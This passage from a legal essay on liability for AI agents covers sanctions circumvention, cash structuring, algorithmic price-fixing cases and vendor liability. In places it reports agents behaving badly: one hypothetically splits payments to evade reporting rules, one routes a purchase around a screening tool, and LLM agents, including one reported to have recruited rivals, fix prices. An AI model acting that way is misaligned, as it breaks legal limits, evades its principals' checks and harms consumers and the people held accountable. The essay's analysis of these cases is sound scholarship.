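- *Conduct.* Circumvention means keeping up a lawful appearance so as to stay outside the terms of a ban, while having the object or effect of defeating it. Supplying a listed group through a front company can breach the ordinary ban on indirect supply, and in that case it is not circumvention.
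- *State of mind.* The regulation covered people who took part "knowingly and intentionally." People meet this requirement if they seek to defeat the ban. They also meet it if they are aware that taking part may have that effect and accept the possibility.

The last sentence sets out the accepted-risk standard, which resembles what German lawyers call conditional intent. Unlike the American test for willful blindness, it does not require a belief that the forbidden result is highly probable, or any step to avoid finding out. It requires more than negligence, because the person must actually be aware of the risk. The closest American idea is recklessness, but here the person must also accept the risk. In German law, someone who sees a risk but seriously trusts that nothing will happen has not accepted it.

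In 2024 the EU added this standard to Article 12 of Regulation 833/2014, which contains its main trade sanctions against Russia. As quoted in Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), the article now covers people who take part "without deliberately seeking that object or effect" but are aware of the possibility and accept it. The European Union (2025) then added the same standard to its sanctions over the annexation of Crimea.

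According to guidance from the European Commission (2024), participating in a structure set up to get round an asset freeze can be a breach even if no assets reach the listed person. Participation also has consequences outside the criminal courts. Global Sanctions' *EU General Court rejects Beloglazov’s Russia de-listing case* (2026) reports that Dimitry Beloglazov failed to get himself removed from the EU's sanctions list. The court agreed that he had facilitated circumvention by joining a scheme to buy a shareholding from the oligarch Oleg Deripaska.

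### The gambler and the cashier's checks

The ban on splitting cash transactions, or "structuring," depends on the person's purpose. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought eight checks for $9,500 each at different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt. Each bank was an unknowing intermediary because it saw only its own part of the payment.

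Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). The statute punished people for "willfully violating" the ban on structuring, which the majority held required prosecutors to prove Ratzlaf knew that structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg argued that people may split up cash for reasons that are not obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report will attract burglars. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone who splits up cash to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, and so can hardly complain of a lack of notice.

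The ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that the defendants knew structuring was a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived manual for prosecutors. Eight months later, Congress removed the willfulness requirement. Under the current U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, anyone who structures a transaction to evade the report can get up to five years in prison. Williams, in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, argues that the stricter reading of "willful" may still apply to other financial offenses where Congress left the word in. The word remains in the criminal penalty for violating US sanctions.

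A purpose test works well against someone who plans the evasion personally, as Ratzlaf did, but badly when an AI agent devises the plan. Suppose companies had to report every payment above $25,000 to a new foreign supplier, and a manager told an agent to pay $40,000 as quickly as possible. The agent finds that reports cause delays, so it sends two payments of $20,000. It may even record this reason in its log. But the manager wanted speed and never thought about the reports, so no human had the purpose that the offense requires.

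### Rules without a guilty mind

Two EU laws on technology deal with circumvention mostly without requiring proof of intent. The Digital Markets Act (European Union, 2022) regulates the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers", above certain thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with 60 million users might split its service into two with 30 million each. Article 13(1) forbids splitting a service "in order to circumvent" the thresholds, which is a purpose test much like the one for cash. The Act also lets the Commission designate the platform as a gatekeeper despite the split, even if nobody can prove why the platform did it.

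Once a company is a gatekeeper, Article 13(4) forbids any behavior that "undermines effective compliance" with its main duties. This covers contractual, commercial, technical and any other behavior, including interface design. The test is the behavior's effect, so if a gatekeeper's AI agent learned to steer users away from a choice that the law guarantees them, the Commission would not have to show that an employee intended this. The Commission can also step in when a gatekeeper only attempts to circumvent its duties, and specify what the company must do instead.

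Such broad wording is easier to defend here than in a criminal code, where it would be alarming. Gatekeepers are few, know that they are gatekeepers, and must report regularly to the Commission on how they comply, whereas a purchasing manager has no regulator to consult before sending an instruction.

The EU's AI Act (2024) instead extends the original rule so that the evasion no longer works. Under Article 2(1)(c), the act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. Recital 22, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives the reason. A European employer could otherwise hire a company overseas to rank job applicants with an AI system that did not meet EU standards, and import only the ranking. The location of the servers doesn't matter under this rule, though it mattered a great deal in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. It is unclear whether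 the output must be intended for use in the EU. The article applies if the output "is used" there, but the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there, which would protect a provider whose customer unexpectedly sent the results to Europe.

The EU can also aim anti-circumvention measures at a whole country. It first did so in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Such measures can burden honest traders as well as evaders.

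| Rule | State of mind it requires | How it would treat a results-only instruction |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions clause | None for civil penalties, willfulness for crimes | Civil liability, but a crime only if the manager acted willfully |
| EU Regulation 833/2014, Article 12 | Seeking to defeat the ban, or accepting that this may happen | The state of mind fits, but a direct payment falls under the ordinary ban |
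| US structuring ban | Purpose of evading a report | Misses a manager who only wanted a low price |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Purpose for splitting services, none for undermining compliance | An effect test would cover it, but only gatekeepers are bound |
| AI Act, Article 2(1)(c) | None, though the recital mentions intention | Extends only the AI Act's own duties |

### Why accepted risk fits a results-only instruction

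The manager who sets a price and deadline and sees a 40 percent chance of a breach would be delighted if the parts turned out to be lawful, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the manager meant to evade sanctions. An argument from willful blindness probably fails too. But the manager knew that a breach could happen and gave the order anyway. The standard covers people who are aware that their conduct *may* have a forbidden effect, so it also applies naturally to predictions.

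Under a purpose test, managers also benefit from giving vague instructions. Köbis and colleagues found that such instructions encourage cheating, and they also leave less evidence of what the manager wanted. Vagueness helps managers less under an accepted-risk test, because leaving the method open can show that the manager was prepared to accept whatever the agent did.

The word "accept" distinguishes this manager from a more careful one who sees the same 40 percent risk but adds, "Buy only from permitted sellers, and come back to me if you can't find one." The second manager is trying to prevent the breach and would rather have no parts than illegal ones. Leaving out that instruction is some evidence of acceptance because it is so easy to add, but busy people often leave out obvious things.

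Paying a listed supplier would probably not be charged under Article 12, because *Afrasiabi* limits circumvention to conduct outside the ordinary ban, and the ban already covers such payments. EU law can already be strict about them. A company has a defense if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching the sanctions, but the European Union (2024) has stated that a company cannot use this defense if it failed to make simple checks. *Directive 2024/1226* (European Union, 2024) also requires member states to criminalize serious negligence in some trade involving military goods or dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The accepted-risk standard is therefore most useful as a model for offenses that now require purpose or knowledge.

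### Vagueness, chilled delegation and the underlying ban

Almost any delegation *may* lead to a breach. The company whose agent makes 2,000 purchases a year can be practically certain that some will be illegal, and by continuing to use the agent, it in a sense accepts this. Read literally, the accepted-risk standard would make every large user of AI agents a criminal. The court in Düsseldorf had a related worry in *Afrasiabi*, that treating circumvention as a catch-all might make the law too unpredictable. A rule for AI agents should therefore require a substantial and unjustified risk, and tie it to a particular instruction or type of purchase. That would exclude the 0.5 percent risk in purchases generally, but could include the 75 percent risk in buying from new resellers that refuse to name their owners.

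Companies might still delegate less than they should. Ginsburg's shopkeeper shows the risk, because the government conceded that she would be guilty under its reading of the structuring law, and Congress then adopted that reading. Ordinary delegation to an AI agent is much more common than splitting up cash. A nervous company might require a human to approve all 2,000 purchases a year, which would take about 333 hours at ten minutes each, and someone who approves everything without looking adds no protection. The law can reduce this problem by specifying which precautions are enough.

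An anti-evasion rule also depends on a clear rule to protect. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Atilla* (2020), a senior manager at the Turkish bank Halkbank had helped disguise Iranian oil money as private trade and humanitarian aid. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him for conspiring to avoid sanctions that the US Treasury might later impose on the bank. The appeals court held that this instruction was wrong because the ban on evasion "extends only to existing prohibitions." It upheld his conviction only because the jury must also have found that he conspired to export banking services from the US to Iran, which was already illegal.

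A general ban on using AI agents to evade "any law" would be a mistake. A manager can tell fairly clearly from a sanctions list whom the agent may not pay. A duty to act "fairly" or "reasonably" gives much less guidance, and a ban on evading that duty would be even vaguer. Legislators should name the rules they want to protect, though they may have to leave out some that matter.

### A clause on delegation to AI agents

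A clause that took account of these objections might have three parts:

1. *Offense.* A principal commits an offense by giving an AI agent a task, or letting it continue, while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the agent will do what a listed rule forbids, and accepting that risk, if the agent then does it.
2. *Safe harbor.* The principal is not guilty if it took reasonable safeguards and did not know that they would fail.
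3. *Records.* If the principal disabled or erased the agent's records without a good reason, a regulator may presume in a civil case that they would have shown the risk.

#### The mental element

The offense covers letting the agent continue, because a manager may learn of the risk only after the first suspicious payment. It requires an actual breach, unlike the sanctions clause and the Digital Markets Act, which also cover attempts. Punishing managers for risks that never led to a breach would discourage too much lawful delegation, and the ordinary law of attempt can deal with managers who wanted the breach.

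Accepting the risk of a violation should be a separate offense with a lower maximum penalty than a knowing violation. This would avoid the main objection to the doctrine of willful blindness, which is that it convicts managers for knowledge they lacked. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to hold users of AI programs to objective standards would also cover principals who never noticed the risk. That is reasonable for compensation or a civil penalty, but much harsher if the manager could go to prison.

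#### The safe harbor

For an agent that makes purchases, reasonable safeguards would include an instruction to follow the listed rule and stop if it can't, a working screening tool, logs that somebody checks, and a way for the agent to ask a human about a doubtful payment. With a safe harbor, a company would know in advance how much these controls will help, which it can't know when OFAC gives credit at its discretion.

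Companies might paste "obey all sanctions laws" into every instruction and change nothing else. Tests by Li and colleagues showed that some agents often break explicit rules, so a written warning alone is a weak safeguard. A manager who sets an impossible price also knows that the warning may not work. The safe harbor should therefore depend on what the company knew about its own agent, including the results of any trial runs. Small companies may need a simpler requirement, such as using a tested agent with its default protections on.

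#### The burden of proof

In a criminal case, prosecutors should have to prove the breach, the awareness and the acceptance beyond reasonable doubt. The company knows best what safeguards it had, so it should have to produce some evidence of them. The prosecution would then have to disprove the defense. In a civil case, the company could be required to prove that it had those safeguards.

The presumption about missing records should apply only in civil cases. A criminal jury could still infer something from a deleted log, as it can from other suspicious conduct, but the law should not require it to. Even in civil cases, a company should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that it had a privacy policy or an innocent technical failure. Schiavi's proposal to link each agent to a named, answerable person would also help, because investigators would know whose awareness to examine.

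### The clause in the four test cases

Existing law already covers the ordered breach. Prosecutors would use the new offense only as a fallback, perhaps if the manager claimed not to have known for certain that the supplier was still on the list.

The clause is meant for cases like the results-only instruction. The manager saw a 40 percent risk of a breach and did not tell the agent to stay within the law or to stop. The risk was substantial, and saving money on parts does not justify it. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what the manager believed, such as price quotes from lawful sellers or emails about the market. If the agent had a working screening tool and the manager reasonably relied on it, the safe harbor could apply despite the brief instruction.

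In the avoided knowledge case, the company may have thought there was only a 10 percent chance of paying a sanctioned firm. That is too low for willful blindness, but the risk could still be substantial and unjustified, because leaving the screening tool on would have reduced it at almost no cost. The company has no safe harbor, and a regulator could presume that the missing logs would have shown the risk. However, someone first has to prove, probably from bank records, that the agent made the payment. A criminal case would also fail if the employee who switched off the tool suspected nothing.

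The company in the unforeseen breach would not be guilty, because its precautions show that it did not accept the risk that the agent would go through a reseller. A badly drafted clause could attribute the agent's apparent purpose to the company, which would make the company guilty of deliberately evading its own screening tool. Even under a well-drafted clause, the company could lose the safe harbor if it sent the agent out unchanged for a second purchase, because it would know from reading the logs that this agent looks for a reseller when a supplier is rejected.

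## Pricing software as a test of liability through a shared program

Legislators may take years to pass a clause on AI agents, and many never will. Without one, courts have to apply existing legal concepts to the agents. Price-fixing is the best field for judging how well that works, because American prosecutors brought their first case about pricing code in 2015 and judges have heard many more since.

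The main US rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, so it requires an agreement. Two rivals who agree on a price break the law even if the price is reasonable, and their managers can go to prison. The section does not forbid rivals from watching each other and ending up at the same high price without an agreement.

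### Posters and package tours

David Topkins sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. According to Fox Business' *U.S. Announces First Antitrust E-Commerce Prosecution*, prosecutors accused him of conspiring with other sellers from September 2013 to January 2014 to coordinate their prices, using algorithms he had coded. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Topkins had agreed to plead guilty, pay a $20,000 fine and cooperate with the investigation. PYMNTS reported that a British seller, Trod Ltd., later pleaded guilty too. The case was legally simple because people had made the agreement and the code only carried it out, much as an AI agent does when someone orders it to commit a breach.

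In the Lithuanian case *Eturas*, travel agencies that had apparently never spoken to each other used the same online booking system, run by E-Turas. E-Turas sent the agencies an automatic message announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. Lithuania's competition authority fined E-Turas and 29 agencies a total of €1.5 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU travel agency case suggests businesses must actively distance themselves* (2016). Some agencies said they had never received or read the message.

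The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that if an agency knew about the message, a court could presume that it had joined a common plan. The authority could not prove that an agency knew about the message just by showing that E-Turas had sent it. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, by reporting the cap to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of discounts above the cap. A clear objection sent to the system's administrator was enough, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Inadvertent collusion in e-commerce* (2016) explains.

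The ruling stretches the idea of agreement a long way, since an agency could join a price-fixing plan by reading a message and doing nothing. It is still fair to the agencies, because they could have objected with one email. But the ruling depends on somebody having read the message. If an AI agent handles an agency's inbox, it may read about the cap and adjust the agency's prices without telling anyone, and a court would have to decide whether the agency knew about the cap.

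### One vendor, two cities

Cendyn supplies hotels with software that recommends room rates. Hotel guests sued over the software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, and by July 2026 two federal appeals courts had reached opposite results.

Both groups of guests originally alleged a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub and each hotel is a spoke. Such a conspiracy also requires a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. Without that agreement, the hotels only have separate contracts with the same supplier.

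In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Las Vegas guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and argued only that the hotels' separate software licenses had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late checkout, but each would still have the same reason to compete. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports.

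The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, let the Atlantic City guests' lawsuit proceed in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The two sets of allegations differ in a few respects.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the hotels | Claim dropped on appeal | Main claim |
| Pooled confidential data | Not alleged | Each hotel's rates drew on its rivals' current prices and occupancy |
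| Delegated price-setting | Cendyn advertised that clients accept 90% of its prices | Hotels accepted 90%, and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode it |
| Knowledge about rivals | Awareness of rivals' use would not have been enough | Each hotel knew that all of them supplied data, and knew that the others knew |
| Result | Dismissed | Goes ahead |

Delegated pricing hardly distinguishes the cases, since both groups cited the 90 percent figure. The Atlantic City guests won mainly because they alleged pooled data and mutual knowledge. A hotel that reveals its empty rooms to competitors normally hurts itself, because they can use the information to undercut it. Sharing makes more sense if the hotel expects the others to share too and keep their prices up.

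The Third Circuit also relied on the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel has a strong reason to fill its rooms, even at low rates, because guests gamble. In 2017 Atlantic City's casinos took about 72 percent of their revenue from gambling and 11 percent from rooms. But according to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. That seems too strong, because the Las Vegas guests had described a similar shift toward fewer guests at higher rates, and the Ninth Circuit treated it as ordinary profit-seeking.

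The Third and Ninth Circuit opinions are easier to reconcile than some commentary suggests. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* describes them as a split, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the split could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. But the Ninth Circuit wrote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential data among the hotels, and that an agreement to follow Cendyn's prices would be illegal even if the prices were only recommendations. It also left open whether a company restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control over its prices, as some companies may soon do with AI agents.

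The bigger problem is that the outcome depended on how the software worked, which neither group of guests could see. The New Jersey trial judge wanted the guests to explain how the software exchanged the hotels' data, but the Third Circuit found this unreasonable before discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. The guests still have to prove what they alleged, and Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) stresses that the court did not hold the software unlawful. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* explains that the defendants in *Mach v. Yardi*, a California case about rent software, won before trial because the program did not mix landlords' confidential data.

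For cases with pooled data, the Third Circuit borrowed a simple test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. This is a good rule against responsibility laundering, because competitors gain nothing by replacing Bob with a program. It doesn't help when each company has its own program and they share no intermediary.

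### RealPage

The largest dispute concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. From late 2022, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the biggest apartment owners and operators, and the US government later brought its own case. In November 2025 the government and RealPage proposed a settlement:

- The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents.
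- RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old.
- It may not report rental data for any area smaller than a state.
- Landlords must opt in before the software accepts its own recommendations automatically.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025) exaggerated in calling the deal "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy," because the year-old data it allows is a poor guide to what rivals will charge next. But the model can still learn from rivals' confidential records how far rents can rise before tenants leave, and every landlord who uses it benefits.

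The renters did better financially. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is still pursuing its own claims and denies that the federal deal ended them. None of these settlements resolved whether the software was illegal, so other vendors have to guess from the terms what is legal.

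### High prices without an agreement

Economists have found that pricing programs can keep prices high without sharing data or a vendor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, each using its own learning program. In every round, each program observed the prices both had charged in the previous round and chose from 15 possible prices. The programs learned by trial and error which prices earned the most over time. They could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

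Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the programs captured:

gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the two sellers earn as much as a monopolist. In a typical setup, the programs' average gain was about 0.85. A monopolist in this market would earn about 51 percent more than competing sellers, so the programs earned about 43 percent more (0.85 × 51). The gain dropped to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

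The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. Nobody had programmed this retaliation, which cartels also threaten to keep their members from cheating.

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take over a thousand years at one price change a day. Language models are much quicker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They instructed the agents to seek long-run profit, using two prompts that didn't mention collusion. One prompt added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but without that addition they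 were higher and the agents' written plans showed more concern about price wars.

Simulated markets are simpler than real ones, where new sellers can enter and customers behave less predictably. Some evidence also comes from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German gas stations, using sudden changes in their pricing to infer which had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

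More capable agents may also collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited three rival vending-machine agents to fix the price of standard items at $2.50. The model had been instructed to make as much money as possible.

### Why the agreement requirement misses these agents

A customer who sued over prices like those in the first two experiments could allege only that the prices moved together. The Ninth Circuit repeated in *Gibson* that this is lawful even when sellers deliberately respond to each other. The rule is sensible because the owner of a gas station can't help seeing the price across the street, and a court could hardly order her to ignore it.

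But the rule does less damage when people set the prices, because they find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. The Third Circuit quoted an older Supreme Court opinion on the "uncertain and ambiguous signals" that sellers must rely on when they don't talk. A program that detects a price cut within minutes and responds to it every time removes much of that uncertainty, so the rule now protects more harmful behavior than it used to.

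The vending-machine agents did exchange promises. If a court treated their emails as messages from the companies that used them, as it would an order placed by software, it could find an agreement between those companies. However, judges usually define an agreement as a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and no person at either company would have made such a commitment. A civil court might overlook this to compensate customers, but a criminal court would find it hard to justify sending a manager to prison.

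Telling an agent to maximize long-run profit is also a results-only instruction. It is less suspicious than the instruction in the test cases, because almost every company wants long-run profit, while a manager who sets an impossible price for parts has reason to expect a breach.

### New statutes and harmless tools

California amended its antitrust law through Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm," meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The data need not be confidential. Using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting the price it recommends.

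The definition covers two bakeries that each tell the same chatbot the other's posted prices and ask it what to charge. The bakeries still wouldn't be breaking the law, because they have neither agreed on anything nor coerced anyone. For the same reason, the law wouldn't cover the agents that Fish and colleagues tested. The law's main effect may be procedural. Plaintiffs under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, so more of them should reach discovery, where they can find out what the software does.

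New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, in force since December 2025, covers software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord may not follow such recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard. Landlords can be liable without proof that they agreed with each other, and the law has no exception for public data.

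Critics object that such laws will also catch useful tools. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi*, asked whether gas stations that use the same formulas in Excel would be breaking the law. The Third Circuit answered that spreadsheets don't pool confidential data or coordinate prices for most of a market. That is a good answer under federal law, but New York's statute requires neither, so a small landlord who uses a program to compare advertised rents could be at risk. RealPage sued to block the New York law in November 2025, arguing that pricing advice is speech and that the law restricts it unconstitutionally.

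An exception for public data would protect the small landlord but also weaken the law. The programs in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues used only each other's past prices, which are public in most markets. A better compromise might exempt a tool that uses only public data, but end the exemption once a large share of a local market relies on that tool. Even that rule would not reach sellers who each use a different agent.

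### Waiting for the courts

Courts have been more flexible than the wording of the 1890 Sherman Act might suggest. The Third Circuit readily accepted that a program could act as a go-between, and the EU's Court of Justice was willing to infer a common plan from silence. Both extended the idea of agreement to cover software that does what a human organizer could have done.

The Atlantic City guests sued in 2023, and three years later they had won only the right to continue. Companies can adapt much faster than that. A hotel's lawyers now know that pooled confidential data is the main legal risk, so they can advise the hotel to buy a pricing agent that uses only its own records and public prices. Its rivals can do the same, and room prices may stay just as high. A court would then find no agreement, so legislators who want to prevent those prices will have to regulate how the agents set them.

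## Liability of those who supply the agent

In the pricing cases, customers sued both the companies that supplied the software and the companies that used it. Suppliers usually reply that the user is to blame. Workday, whose software helps employers sort job applications, told a court in November 2026 that it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge," according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The user can therefore blame the agent while the supplier blames the user, and if both defenses succeed, the victim has nobody to sue.

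A provider can be liable for helping a user break the law or for breaking a rule that binds the provider itself. Helping is hard to prove because US courts require much more than the provider knowing that some users break the law.

### From video recorders to internet access

Much of this law comes from copyright, where courts have repeatedly had to decide whether suppliers of new copying technology are liable for how people use it. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling Betamax video recorders. Some buyers copied films illegally, but many only recorded programs to watch later.

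In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, had given away file-sharing software. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of songs, which helped courts find it liable. The newer programs had no central index. Users' computers found and copied files from one another, so the companies didn't know about any particular copy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could still be liable because they had promoted illegal copying. They had courted Napster's former users, made no effort to filter out copyrighted files, and earned more from advertising as copying increased. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself.

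*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) applied similar reasoning to terrorism. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The companies allegedly knew that the group had used their platforms for years, and their algorithms recommended its videos. The Court held that liability requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, as Just Security recounts. The platforms had served the group like any other user, and nothing connected their services to this attack. The Court did treat knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so very substantial help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge.

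In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who sold to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if they knowingly broke a gun law, for example by aiding an illegal sale. Mexico alleged that the makers knew some dealers were corrupt, refused to tighten their distribution, and designed pistols, some with Spanish names, to appeal to cartels. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because an aider has to want the crime to succeed, and the allegations showed at most indifference. Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and the makers mostly sold to wholesalers, who supplied both honest and dishonest dealers. The pistols might also appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

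In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Cox, an internet provider with millions of customers, received 163,148 notices in about two years identifying connections that its subscribers had used for illegal copying. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for copying in that period and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the damages but upheld Cox's liability for contributory infringement, reasoning that a company is liable if it keeps supplying a service to customers it knows will infringe.

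On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. A provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- *Inducement:* the provider actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster did.
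- *A tailored service:* the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. All nine justices agreed that it should win, but Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that Justices Sotomayor and Jackson objected to the majority closing off other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. Their objection matters for AI agents because *Taamneh*'s sliding scale leaves room for a case against a provider whose help is unusually extensive, whereas the two categories in *Cox* leave almost none. *Cox* is a copyright decision, though, and Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* mentions only "potential implications" for generative AI.

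### Detailed help with nobody watching

Criminal prosecutors face the same obstacle. In 2014 they charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Officials had warned the company several times, and it allegedly kept shipping even after some pharmacy owners were arrested. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. They did convict executives of Backpage, a site that ran prostitution ads. Just Security attributes the difference to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them. FedEx carried everyone's parcels the same way, while Backpage employees edited ads to help users evade law enforcement and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators.

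An AI agent can give more detailed help than Cox did by carrying data or FedEx did by carrying boxes. A purchasing agent, for example, finds the supplier, writes the emails and makes the payment. Backpage's editing was evidence of intent because its employees knew what they were editing. But if an agent does the same work for a million customers, the provider's employees may have read none of it. A prosecutor could then show that the provider helped a great deal, but not that anyone there wanted the crime to succeed.

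A provider's legal position changes once one of its employees reviews what an agent is doing. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime with full advance knowledge of it intends to help commit it. An employee who reads a flagged order to a sanctioned supplier and releases it probably meets that standard. This gives providers the same reason to avoid reviewing orders that principals have under the rules on willful blindness.

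### The provider as the customer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software. All of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Federal discrimination law mostly binds employers, and Workday was not going to employ the plaintiff. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated the traditional job of rejecting applicants to its tools. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her as writing that the software was not applying employers' criteria "in a rote way." She contrasted it with spreadsheets and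 email, to which nobody delegates responsibility.

The agent in this ruling is the company Workday, which uses the software to do the job. This avoids the difficulty of treating a program as an agent, because Workday can consent to act for a customer, be sued and pay damages. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the judge relied partly on the need to close loopholes. If a vendor secretly designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, an employer who didn't know could not be guilty of intentional discrimination, and neither could anyone else unless the law covered the vendor.

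In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed as a collective action, so other rejected applicants over 40 could receive notice and join. One of the tools at issue compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone because employers make the decisions. The judge replied that taking part in a decision includes more than automatically rejecting someone. When Workday warned that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people, she answered that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025)).

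In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case refused to dismiss most of an amended complaint, including a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10 Workday asked the court to break up that group and not to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of those who joined, and that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. People joined because they had been turned down, so their experiences can't show whether the software turned down more people than it should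 have, which weakens the second argument. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

The theory works partly because the main claims concern disparate impact, meaning a rule or tool that disadvantages a protected group without justification. These claims don't require proof that Workday wanted to reject older people. For an offense that requires intent, the difficulty of proving it would remain.

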